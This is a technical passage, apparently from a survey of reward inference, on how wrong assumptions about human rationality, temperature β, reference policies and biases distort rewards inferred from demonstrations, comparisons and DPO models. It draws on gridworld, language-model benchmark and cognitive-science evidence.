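The simulated people walk across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors toward a goal in the bottom-right corner. The reward function gives each color a number, and the four numbers form a unit vector. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors, spread over the unit sphere.

People give three types of feedback. A demonstration is a walk through the grid, a comparison picks the better of two walks, and an e-stop halts a robot at some point on its planned walk. The probability of each choice rises exponentially with β times its value. Ghosal and colleagues call all three models Boltzmann-rational, but in demonstrations the value of an action includes an entropy bonus for later choices, so the demonstration model is closer to MCE.

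The learner sees five pieces of feedback, computes the probability of each of the 1,000 rewards, and plans for their average. Ghosal and colleagues measure regret on a scale where the optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. They compare three learners. The default learner assumes β is 1, and the oracle knows the true value. The fitted learner first watches the person pursue four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and picks the β that makes this feedback most probable.

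The fitted learner's estimates of β had a mean error of about 0.05, and its regret was close to the oracle's. The default learner did much worse when people were very noisy, but its regret was about the same as the others' when people were more careful than it assumed.

Underestimating β did increase a different measure, the squared error between the inferred and true reward vectors. Ghosal and colleagues explain that adding a constant to a reward can change its numbers without changing the resulting behavior. Averaging probably contributes too. With a low β, the learner treats the feedback as noisy and spreads its belief over much of the sphere, and the average of such widely spread unit vectors is short. A short vector has a large squared error but can still point in the right direction.

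### Why overestimating β does more harm

The asymmetry comes mainly from mistakes. Suppose someone chooses an option that is worse than the best one by 3 units of their own reward. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes β' gives this choice a probability below exp(−3β'), a bound that Ghosal and colleagues prove in general form. The bound is 5% if β' is 1, and about 3 in 10 million if β' is 5. A learner that assumes almost no mistakes will therefore reject the true reward after seeing one, if the choice is a good one under some other candidate reward.

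They also state two propositions. First, the learner becomes more confident as β' rises. At β' = 0 it ignores the feedback, and as β' approaches infinity it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. Second, if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β' is, so a low β' does no harm.

Both have exceptions. Suppose the bridge saves the commuter 1 minute, and the only other candidate is a saving of 3 minutes. A commuter who never errs takes the bridge. At β' = 1, the learner gives this choice a probability of 73% under the true reward and 95% under the other, so the true reward is less likely than the other. The proof fails here because it maximizes only the numerator of the choice probability and leaves out the denominator. As β' rises further, both probabilities approach 100%, so the learner becomes less confident again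 about which reward is true. The bridge is faster under both candidates, so the learner still gives good advice at this fork for any β'.

### Why the temperature theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes unlimited data and an observer who can rescale the reward to fit it, but the gridworld learner has five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of rewards, all of the same magnitude, so it can't rescale them.

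A small calculation shows what the fixed list does. Suppose the commuter's temperature is 5 minutes and the bridge is 7 minutes faster, so the commuter takes it on 80% of mornings. The observer considers only two rewards, and starts out thinking them equally probable. Under the true one, the bridge is 7 minutes faster, and under the false one, the old town is 1 minute faster. (Two rewards of equal length can differ like this at one fork if the second attaches more importance to other parts of the map.)

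| Assumed temperature | Probability of the true reward after 10 mornings (8 on the bridge) | After 100 mornings (80 on the bridge) | Bridge's advantage if any reward is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes (β too low) | 70% | 99.98% | 34.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes (correct) | 93% | over 99.99% | 6.9 minutes |
| 1 minute (β too high) | 5% | under 0.01% | 1.4 minutes |

The last column illustrates the theorem. When the scale of the reward is free, all three observers conclude that the bridge is faster. With only two candidate rewards, the observer who assumes a temperature of 1 minute can't choose a 1.4-minute advantage for the bridge. If the bridge were 7 minutes faster, this observer would expect the commuter to miss it about once in 1,100 mornings, so 20 misses in 100 are overwhelming evidence against the true reward. Under the false reward, the observer would expect 27 mornings on the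 bridge instead of 80, which is a poor fit but a better one than the true reward gives. The observer therefore chooses the false reward, and more data makes it more confident in that choice.

The observer who assumes 25 minutes has no exact fit either, but the closer candidate happens to be the true one. Underestimating β isn't always this safe. Suppose the commuter's temperature is 1 minute and the bridge saves 2 minutes, so they take it on 88% of mornings. An observer who assumes a temperature of 5 minutes and must choose between savings of 2 and 7 minutes will eventually settle on 7. As in the earlier roadworks example, this observer would still recommend the bridge if it were delayed by 5 minutes. The gridworld learner plans with the inferred reward alone, without adding a known cost such as this delay, so its regret gives little evidence about errors of this kind.

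A short log can also favor the wrong reward, and an observer who assumes too low a temperature will be too confident in it. Suppose the two candidate rewards are that the bridge is 7 minutes faster and that the old town is 7 minutes faster. The bridge is actually better for the commuter, whose temperature is 5 minutes. There is still about a 5% chance that the commuter takes the old town on exactly three of the first five mornings. After such a run, an observer with the correct temperature gives the wrong reward a probability of 80%, while one who assumes 1 minute gives it 99.9%. Both would recommend the old town for now, but the second would see no reason to keep observing the commuter.

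A grid of 1,000 rewards will often contain a closer fit than a list of two, so the distortion should usually be milder than in the table. But whenever the reward scale is fixed, β acts as a weight on each piece of feedback rather than as a unit of measurement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deliberately uses β this way, varying it across comparisons according to how reliable each is likely to be.

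### Demonstrators with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who plan badly. Myopic people discount the future too heavily. People with an extremal bias care too much about the most intense moment of a walk, and when the bias is strongest, they maximize only the highest reward along it. Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes by a factor that depends on a parameter τ. When τ is negative, they are pessimists instead.

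All of them choose with β = 1 given their biased values, but no single β in an unbiased model reproduces their behavior. Their noise still has the exponential form that goes with Shannon entropy, so these simulations test a wrong account of planning rather than a wrong regularizer, as when the learner assumes Shannon entropy but the demonstrator uses Tsallis entropy.

Fitting β helped with myopia and with the extremal bias. For demonstrators who had both, the results were:

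| Learner | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Default, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Oracle, which knows the biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The gap between the fitted learner and the oracle was well within the noise here but large in many other settings. For optimism, fitting β did not help, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero.

This is partly because the β that best describes an optimist varies with the reward, so a learner that calibrates β on known rewards applies the wrong value to the unknown one. For myopic people, the best β hardly varies. Very strong optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40) also produces behavior that no candidate reward comes close to explaining.

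However, a good fit doesn't guarantee accurate reward inference. With a discount factor of 0.1, myopic people behaved almost exactly as the model predicted and the fitted β was stable, but the fitted learner did worse than the oracle. All the candidate rewards explained such short-sighted behavior about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one.

Myopia is a wrong discount factor, and optimism is wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that no useful guarantee exists for either error, but their counterexamples depend on large shaping terms. A reward vector of four numbers with a fixed norm leaves little room for such terms, which may be why fitting β worked as well as it did for myopia.

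The direction of the error mattered here too. The default learner came closer to the other two when it assumed a β of 0.5 for myopic demonstrators, and fell further behind when it assumed a β of 5. In a three-lane driving simulator, Ghosal and colleagues found similar gains from fitting β, again for myopia and the extremal bias.

The type of feedback can matter more than the value of β. Someone who compares two finished walks doesn't have to predict anything, so optimism about outcomes can't affect the answer. Myopia can affect comparisons, and fitting β helped in that case, but over a narrower range of discount factors. For myopic e-stops, the improvement was slight and not significant.

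### Choosing what to ask

A learner that can choose its questions uses β twice, first to predict which type of feedback will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. Demonstrations are the most informative when people are careful, because each one is a choice among all possible walks. When people are noisy, comparisons are more informative, even if β is the same for both types of feedback. Many walks reveal little about the reward, and a noisy demonstrator often picks one of those. With a comparison, the learner can choose two revealing options for the person to compare.

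Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the right β matters for choosing questions and for interpreting answers by giving the learner the true β for one and a default for the other. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The true β mattered a great deal for choosing questions, because the default understated how reliable comparisons were. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. With the default, the learner mostly chose demonstrations, which were the most reliable type, but the default greatly overstated their reliability, so the true β mattered more for interpreting answers.

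*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a more reassuring result for a method that chooses which conversations to show and which people to ask. In a simulation, the method's performance remained stable when it made these choices with a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 added to each person's β. This test covers only the choice of questions, so it leaves out the effect that did the most damage in the second gridworld test.

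### Seven people in the same gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people, aged 21 to 58, who steered through the grid with arrow keys while the screen showed the reward for each color. Demonstrations were hard because the game advanced six steps a second, and anyone who didn't press a key in time kept moving in the same direction. Comparisons were easy because they had no time limit and came with a count of the steps on each color.

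Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth, and repeating this for each reward gave 35 trials. A fitted β performed better than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). The two did not differ significantly for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly (p = 0.34).

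The study had only seven participants, and their 35 trials are not independent. The error bars are calculated across trials. If the significance tests also treat the trials as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The mistakes came largely from an awkward interface, so the study is better evidence about slips of the hand than about poor judgment.

The participants also pursued rewards that the experimenters had assigned, which made calibration possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is otherwise not identifiable. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a calibration reward may be difficult outside the laboratory. People may also follow a reward shown on a screen with more or less care than they pursue what they actually want.

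### Reading a reward off a language model

In the gridworlds, the reference policy is uniform and the learner knows it. With language models, researchers can test what happens when an observer assumes the wrong reference policy, because developers often have a copy of the true one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is λ log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), plus a term that cancels when an observer compares responses to the same prompt. Here π is the trained model and ρ is the reference model.

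To compute this reward, an observer runs both models on the response and sums the differences in log probability for each token (a word or part of a word), as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes. Papers on DPO usually write β for the coefficient called λ here. In the gridworlds, β is the inverse of λ.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that the running total after any number of tokens equals λ log E[exp(r/λ)], where the expectation is over the reference model's possible completions of the response. This is the smoothed maximum from the formula for V(s), with ρ as the reference policy. It is close to the average reward of those completions when λ is high and to the best reward when λ is low. An observer can therefore score each step of a mathematical solution without labels for individual steps.

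A wrong λ can't change which of two responses scores higher, because λ only multiplies the difference between their scores. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves λ out of its scores. Leaving out ρ as well could change which response scores higher.

Suppose the reference model gives a long correct answer a log probability of −200 and a short wrong answer a log probability of −100. Training raises the first to −195 and lowers the second to −105. The differences from the reference are +5 and −5, so the implicit reward favors the correct answer by 10λ. An observer who ignores the reference compares −195 with −105 and favors the wrong answer by 90λ. The omission adds λ log ρ to the reward, which is the habit term derived earlier for someone who assumes a uniform default. This term favors responses the reference model tended to write. It also favors short responses, because every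 extra token lowers a response's probability.

### Leaving out the reference model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, measured the effect in 14 models trained with DPO. Their benchmark contains prompts with one good and one bad response, and a model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the good response higher. Guessing gives 50%. With the reference, the models' average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 82.2%. Without it, every model did worse, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. The average loss was 11.6 points, but it varied greatly between categories:

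| Category | Average change without the reference | Range across the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 points | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle differences) | −20.8 points | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −28.3 points | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 points | −1.6 to +13.7 |

The gain in reasoning may be small because many of those pairs consist of correct code and a copy with a bug, which differ by only a token or two. A reference model trained on ordinary code probably already assigns the correct version a higher probability. The habit term then favors the correct version, and the two versions are so close in length that length barely distorts the term.

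In the Chat category, 11 of the models lost accuracy without a reference model, but three Qwen chat models, which had scored only 54% to 62% with one, gained 25 to 36 points. Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's developers did not document which reference model they had used. If the benchmark paired these three models with the wrong one, removing it could easily have raised their scores.

In the same paper, Lambert and colleagues tested a wrong reference directly. When they used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. They give no figures, but this seems worse than using no reference, since the reference-free averages were all between 59% and 67%. The error is λ log(ρ/ρ'), where ρ' is the wrong model. Small disagreements between two models add up over hundreds of tokens and can outweigh the effect of training. Unlike log ρ, their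 sum needn't be related to the quality of a response.

*RM-Bench* (2024) made a cleaner comparison, using one reference model and four preference datasets. For each dataset, it tested an existing DPO model and an existing classifier, both trained on that data. The same strong language model wrote the good and bad responses, which differ subtly in content, and the benchmark varies their length and formatting separately.

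| Training data | DPO without the reference | Classifier | DPO with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

The DPO models beat the classifiers on all four datasets when the reference was included and lost to them on all four when it was left out. Without the reference, two of the models did worse than guessing, so the habit term outweighed the preferences they had learned.

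*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports an exception. Its method scores the steps of solutions to mathematics problems and picks the best of several solutions. Leaving out the reference reduced accuracy little or not at all when the scoring model was built from a strong model that had already gone through preference training, such as Llama-3.1-Instruct. This fits the earlier finding that a habit does little damage if the demonstrator formed it by pursuing the same goals. If earlier training made good answers more probable under ρ, log ρ contains part of the reward the observer is looking for. Leaving out the reference also avoids running a second model, but an observer needs some evidence that the exception applies.

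Later benchmarks keep the same formula. If the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1 for every response, which is equivalent to assuming a uniform reference when comparing responses. *RMGAP* requires both the policy and the reference model, and reports an average score of 55.4 for a DPO model and 70.0 for the leading classifier. The two also differ in base model and training data, so the gap is not clear evidence about the effect of the reference.

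### A tempered reference policy

An observer may know which reference model the demonstrator started from but not how strongly it acted as a default. One way to vary that strength is to raise the model's probabilities to a power α and rescale them to sum to one. An α above 1 makes the probabilities more concentrated, an α between 0 and 1 makes them more even, and α = 0 makes them uniform. This is called tempering because α works like an inverse temperature.

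Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, prove that tempering the reference has the same effect as adding a multiple of its log probability to the reward. In the notation used here, a demonstrator with reward r and a tempered default behaves according to

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^α exp(r(x,y)/λ).

We can split ρ^α into ρ and ρ^(α−1), and move the second factor into the exponential:

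π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp([r(x,y) + λ(α − 1) log ρ(y|x)]/λ).

Someone with the plain default ρ would behave in exactly this way if their reward were r + λ(α − 1) log ρ. Wang and colleagues use this result to design policies from known rewards, but it applies equally to inferring rewards from behavior. If the true reward is r, an observer who assumes the plain default will infer r + λ(α − 1) log ρ.

Suppose a commuter with a temperature of 5 minutes has no preference between the bridge and the old town, and a navigation app recommends the bridge on 80% of mornings. If the commuter follows the app with α = 2, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and they take the bridge on 94% of mornings. An observer who assumes α = 1 infers that the bridge is better by 5 log 4, or 6.9 minutes. If the commuter's α is instead 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the same observer infers that the old town is better by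 3.5 minutes.

An error in the reference policy's temperature therefore makes the reference policy wrong, not λ, and it can create a preference where there was none. Wang and colleagues also allow a negative α, which favors outputs that are unlikely under the reference model.

In practice, people temper language models one token at a time, for example by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which corresponds to an α of about 1.4. The equivalence then holds for each token, but the rescaling at each step depends on the tokens before it, so the result generally differs from tempering whole responses. An observer who applies the formula to a whole response would miss this difference. In Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, each answer was a single letter, so both kinds of tempering gave the same result.

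A demonstrator can also have several reference policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the case where the penalty is a weighted sum of the divergences from each one. The best policy is the same as it would be with a single reference policy equal to their weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the commuter gives equal weight to the app, which recommends the bridge on 80% of mornings, and to an old habit of taking it on 10%. The combined default is 40%, below the simple average of 45%. A commuter with no preference and a temperature of 5 minutes will take the bridge on 40% of mornings. An observer who knows about the app but not the habit infers that the old town is better by 9.0 minutes. Earlier work approximated the combined default by a harmonic mean, which gives 35%. An observer who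 knew both defaults but used that approximation would infer that the bridge was better by 1.0 minutes.

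## Measurements of how people depart from the assumed model

Most of the demonstrators so far were simulated, and researchers chose how each would depart from the observer's model. Psychologists and economists have studied how real people depart from it, and they know most about departures from the assumed reference policy.

### A default made of past behavior

Policy compression is a theory of habit from cognitive science. It assumes that acting differently in different situations takes up memory, so people give up some reward to keep their policies simple. The complexity of a policy is the mutual information between states and actions,

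Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/P(a)),

where P(s) is how often each state occurs and P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from P(a), so a person's own average behavior serves as the reference policy. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the best policy as

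π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)),

with β = 1/λ.

An experiment tested the theory on 200 people recruited online for three tasks. In each task, people saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press. In one task, two of the images each had two keys that always earned the reward, and one of those keys also worked for the third image. Someone with no default would press an image's two rewarded keys equally often. People preferred the shared key, by 0.31 standard deviations for one image and 0.34 for the other.

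In another task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they favored the key that was right for the common image over an equally bad key, by 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. Neither preference appeared in the control conditions, where no key was more useful overall.

These effects are modest, and they are better evidence that a default exists than that the exact formula is right. Several versions of the theory fitted the choices and response times about equally well, so Lai and Gershman chose among them by comparing simulated learning curves with the real ones. Most people also earned less than the theoretical maximum for policies as complex as theirs.

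Even a default of this kind can seriously distort the reward inferred from the commuter's choices. Suppose the bridge is 6 minutes faster than the old town on 60% of mornings and 6 minutes slower on the rest, when traffic is heavy. The commuter checks the traffic, then chooses a route according to the policy compression formula. The observer knows λ but assumes a uniform default.

| Temperature | Bridge share in light traffic | Bridge share in heavy traffic | Bridge's inferred advantage in light traffic | Bridge's inferred advantage in heavy traffic |
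|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 95% | 13% | +7.2 minutes | −4.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 88% | 40% | +9.9 minutes | −2.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 91% | 75% | +22.8 minutes | +10.8 minutes |

At a temperature of 5 minutes, the commuter takes the bridge on 69% of mornings overall, and this default adds 3.9 minutes to the bridge's apparent advantage in any traffic. At 10 minutes, the default is so strong that the observer thinks the bridge is faster even in heavy traffic. In the earlier derivation, a habit formed by pursuing the same goals under the same conditions was nearly harmless, but that habit could differ from state to state. Because this default is the same in light and heavy traffic, what it adds to the inferred reward can't be a multiple of the true reward.

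Under policy compression, the default is the commuter's average behavior, so the observer can calculate it from the log and correct for it. Dividing the choice probabilities by this average recovers the true 6 minutes in every row. But the observer can't confirm from the log alone that this is the right default. That evidence has to come from experiments like Lai and Gershman's, where the rewards are known.

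The default also changes with the environment. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) contrasts this changing default with the fixed reference policy of ordinary Kullback–Leibler penalties. If heavy traffic becomes more common, the commuter will take the bridge less often overall, so the default will favor the bridge less. An observer who keeps using the old default will therefore mispredict the commuter's new behavior.

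Lai and Gershman note that other kinds of repetition, such as motor habits, may occur alongside this one. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* reports that in restless bandit tasks, where the payoffs of several options drift over time, people tend to repeat earlier choices as well as their most recent one. They also try uncertain options to learn about them. An observer whose model leaves out both tendencies will mistake them for preferences.

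### Rational inattention

The economists Matějka and McKay (2015) derived the same formula from a different assumption in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. They consider someone who does not know what each option is worth but can learn more before choosing. Learning lowers the person's payoff by λ for each unit by which it reduces their uncertainty, measured by entropy. The person decides how much to learn and about what, and then picks the option that looks best.

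Such a person never pays to distinguish between two findings that would lead to the same choice. Each option therefore goes with a single finding, and the cost of information is λ times the mutual information between states and actions. This is the same penalty as in policy compression. If option i is really worth vᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ),

where the sum is over all options j. Pᵢ⁰ is the probability of choosing option i before learning anything about today's values, and it acts as the reference policy. It depends on the person's prior beliefs and on λ. In the traffic example, if λ is above 14.8 minutes, checking the traffic isn't worth the trouble and the commuter always takes the bridge.

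In this theory, a uniform default is correct when the person can't tell the options apart before investigating them. Matějka and McKay prove that the prior probabilities are then equal and the formula becomes the ordinary logit. This condition might hold for a visitor choosing between two unfamiliar roads, but it doesn't hold for a commuter who has driven both for years.

Duplicate options are no longer a problem if the person knows they are duplicates. Someone who knows that a red bus and a blue bus are equally fast will ignore one of them, so adding the blue bus takes no passengers from the train. But suppose the person believes that exactly one of the buses is fast, and that the train is better than a slow bus but worse than a fast one. Then it may be worth finding out which bus is fast and taking it instead of the train. The options are the same in both cases, so an observer has to know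 the person's beliefs as well as the options.

Adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which can't happen in any random utility model, the standard type of choice model in econometrics. An analyst can test the theory without knowing the payoffs or the person's beliefs, by checking whether the ratio of two options' probabilities stays the same when only a third option's outcome changes.

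### Temperature and time pressure

The experiments on policy compression measure the complexity and randomness of people's choices, which are related to temperature but not identical to it. Within one task, a higher β means a more complex policy, but the relationship between β and complexity differs from task to task.

In Lai and Gershman's third task, people had either 2 seconds or 1 second to respond. The shorter limit reduced the complexity of their policies by 0.50 standard deviations and increased the randomness of their choices by 0.39. One key was right for two of the three images. Under time pressure, people mistakenly pressed it more often for the third image, but they did not press the third image's key significantly more often for the other two. Raising the temperature in a model with a uniform default would not produce this asymmetry.

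Liu and Gershman found a similar pattern with more options. They analyzed responses from 75 people who saw six images and had seven keys. Six of the keys each matched one image, earning 1 point for that image and losing 0.18 for any other. The seventh was a safe key that always earned 0.2. People had 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds to respond and pressed the safe key more often when they had less time.

With these payoffs, a Boltzmann-rational model predicts the safe key on at most about 15% of trials at any temperature, because very noisy behavior spreads evenly over all seven keys. Under policy compression, someone with no time to take in the image presses the safe key every time. People also used fewer different keys when rushed. An observer who assumed they considered all seven would conclude that the unused keys were bad, although each was the best key for one image. Liu and Gershman excluded 26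 people for missing too many deadlines, so their sample probably lacks the people who coped worst with time pressure.

People also differ in how complex their policies are. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, found that patients with schizophrenia used simpler policies on average than healthy people. Among Lai and Gershman's 200 participants, the complexity of a person's policy in one task correlated at between 0.43 and 0.57 with its complexity in another. Complexity in one task therefore predicts only a fifth to a third of the variation in the other, even though the tasks were nearly identical. A temperature estimated from someone's driving may not accurately predict how carefully they choose a doctor.

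Even a precise estimate of β from these tasks would not separate temperature from the size of the reward, because choices depend only on the ratio of the two. An experimenter knows how many points each key earns but not how much a participant cares about points. A participant with a low β may choose noisily or may not value the bonus much. Lai and Gershman likewise can't tell whether a simple policy reflects limited capacity or limited effort.

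Imperfect learning can also look like a high temperature. In Liu and Gershman's study, people who were more accurate in training used more complex policies in the test (correlation 0.79). A cluster of 13 people earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had learned the values of the keys poorly, and a simulation with errors added to the values produced similar results.

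λ may also change with the stakes. If acquiring each unit of information reduces utility by a fixed amount, doubling every payoff makes people choose more carefully. If people instead have a fixed capacity for information, they use all of it at both levels of stakes, so doubling the payoffs leaves their choices unchanged. Matějka and McKay's formula still applies in this second case, but λ is then the marginal value of capacity, which doubles with the payoffs. An observer therefore can't apply a temperature measured in a game for small prizes to major decisions without knowing which assumption is closer to the truth.

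### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models treat a person's mistakes as independent, so seeing the commuter take the slower road on Monday does not change the prediction for Tuesday. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than this and propose a model in which a person picks a whole policy at random and then follows it. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is its expected discounted reward. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone who picks a bad one will repeat its mistakes, so an observer can use past actions to predict future ones.

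Laidlaw and Dragan tested their new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and each model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far. In all three kitchens, the MCE model, which they call Boltzmann-rational, did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behavior cloning, which learns to imitate people from recordings of other games. The only human data it used were the player's own actions in a game of about three minutes.

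The contrast is less stark in an appendix analysis that excludes "stay" actions, in which the player did nothing. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so any model that often predicted it scored well. Without these actions, the MCE model's predictions improved but were still worse than those of the other two models. Laidlaw and Dragan set the temperature to the highest value at which the models still earned a reasonable reward, instead of fitting it to people. A fitted temperature might have helped the MCE model, but no temperature would let it learn from a player's earlier mistakes.

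To see how repeated mistakes affect reward inference, suppose the bridge is 3 minutes faster and λ is 5 minutes. The commuter chooses a road once by the Boltzmann-rational rule, with a 35% chance of choosing the old town, and then sticks to it. The observer considers only two possibilities: the bridge is 3 minutes faster, or the old town is. One choice of the old town favors the wrong reward by odds of 1.8 to 1. After 20 mornings in the old town, an observer who treats them as independent choices puts the odds at about 163,000 to 1. But the commuter made only one decision, so the odds should still be 1.8 to 1.

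Laidlaw and Dragan argue, without testing reward inference, that a model that can't explain behavior when the reward is known can't infer the right reward from behavior. This is too strong as a general rule, because a Boltzmann-rational observer recovers the optimal policies from anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. But people who repeat the same mistake don't meet that condition, so the argument does apply to the behavior Laidlaw and Dragan describe.

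This consistency also limits how much correcting for average behavior can help. Policy compression assumes the same default behavior in every state, but a player who always goes the long way around one counter has a habit tied to that place. Correcting for the player's average would leave most of this habit in the inferred reward.

### From errors in the model to errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far a given departure from the assumed model can shift the inferred reward. The reward has parameters θ, with true value θ*, and the observer infers the value θ̃ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the demonstrator's policy from the model's.

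Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a small departure from the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as we like in every state, but for whom the inferred reward's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who, only when their reward is θ*, strongly favors tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals contain every action in the data but are so narrow that favoring them hardly changes the policy. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

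Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. The expected squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D is the average divergence at θ* over the states that the demonstrator visits. Because the left side is squared, halving D reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%.

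With unlimited data, the inferred θ̃ fits the demonstrations at least as well as θ* does, and their average log probabilities differ by at most D. By strong log-concavity, the fit at any other point is worse than at θ̃ by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃. The squared distance between θ̃ and θ* therefore can't exceed 2D/c. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the demonstrator and the model, but this argument requires it only for the model, where an observer can check it.

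For the commuter, let θ be the bridge's advantage in minutes, with λ = 5. The curvature is p(1 − p)/λ², where p is the probability of taking the bridge, so it is smallest when the commuter is almost certain to choose one road. If the advantage could be as large as 30 minutes either way, c is about 0.0001. Suppose the model predicts that the commuter takes the bridge on 80% of mornings, and the commuter takes it on 79%. The theorem then bounds the error at 2.5 minutes, while the actual error is 0.3 minutes.

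Planning can break the condition, as Hong and colleagues show with a 3-by-3 grid where going up from the center is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. An observer who sees someone go up finds θ = 2 and θ = 8 equally plausible, and a slight error in the model could lead the observer to infer either one. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the condition holds, so their objection matters for ordinary planning problems as well as contrived ones.

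Hong and colleagues also bound D for demonstrators whose discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that no useful guarantee exists. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the demonstrations determine θ uniquely, which rules out the large shaping terms in Skalse and Abate's counterexamples. The bound is very loose. In a gridworld with five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound on D is 500 when the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the demonstrator's is 0.97. By comparison, a demonstrator who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that chooses among five actions at random.

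The distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ* can also be misleading. A wrong temperature can make it large without changing how policies are ranked, and it can be small even when a preference is reversed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more robust measures exist, but they avoid measuring lost reward because some new environment could greatly magnify any small error.

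The simulated demonstrators discounted the future too heavily, misjudged how their actions would turn out, or were still learning the task. Errors in the inferred reward grew steadily with D. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position, from 0 to 1.

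Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all 10 people and used it as the demonstrator. The observer's model followed this policy with probability α and a nearly optimal one otherwise. As α increased, the error in the inferred position fell without jumping. The lack of jumps is more informative than the small final error, which was guaranteed because the model matches the demonstrator exactly at α = 1.

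This result is encouraging, but the test covers only one way of moving from a wrong model to the right one. Combining 10 people into one policy also removes the differences between them and much of the consistency in each person's mistakes. And because the inferred parameter is a position on the screen, the test provides little evidence about errors in the scale of a reward.

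## Evidence from econometric models of choice

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before IRL existed, and they usually explain erratic behavior with random shocks rather than a penalty on the policy. In their models, each option has an average value, which the analyst wants to know, plus a shock that only the chooser sees. The commuter takes whichever road has the higher total that morning, and the log contains both roads because the shocks change from day to day. The analyst has to assume a distribution for the shocks, and assuming the wrong one distorts the inferred values.

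### From shocks to a regularizer

Choosing a distribution for the shocks is the same problem as choosing a regularizer. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, use a theorem showing that in any model with additive shocks, the choice probabilities are those of someone who receives no shocks but incurs a penalty that depends on the probabilities.

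To see why, let v(a) be the average value of option a and ε(a) its shock. The average value of the option that the person ends up choosing is

W(v) = E[maxₐ (v(a) + ε(a))].

A slight increase in v(a) raises the maximum only on the occasions when the person picks a, so the slope of W with respect to v(a) is the probability p(a). W is also convex, and we can define a penalty from it:

Ω(p) = maxᵥ [Σ p(a)v(a) − W(v)].

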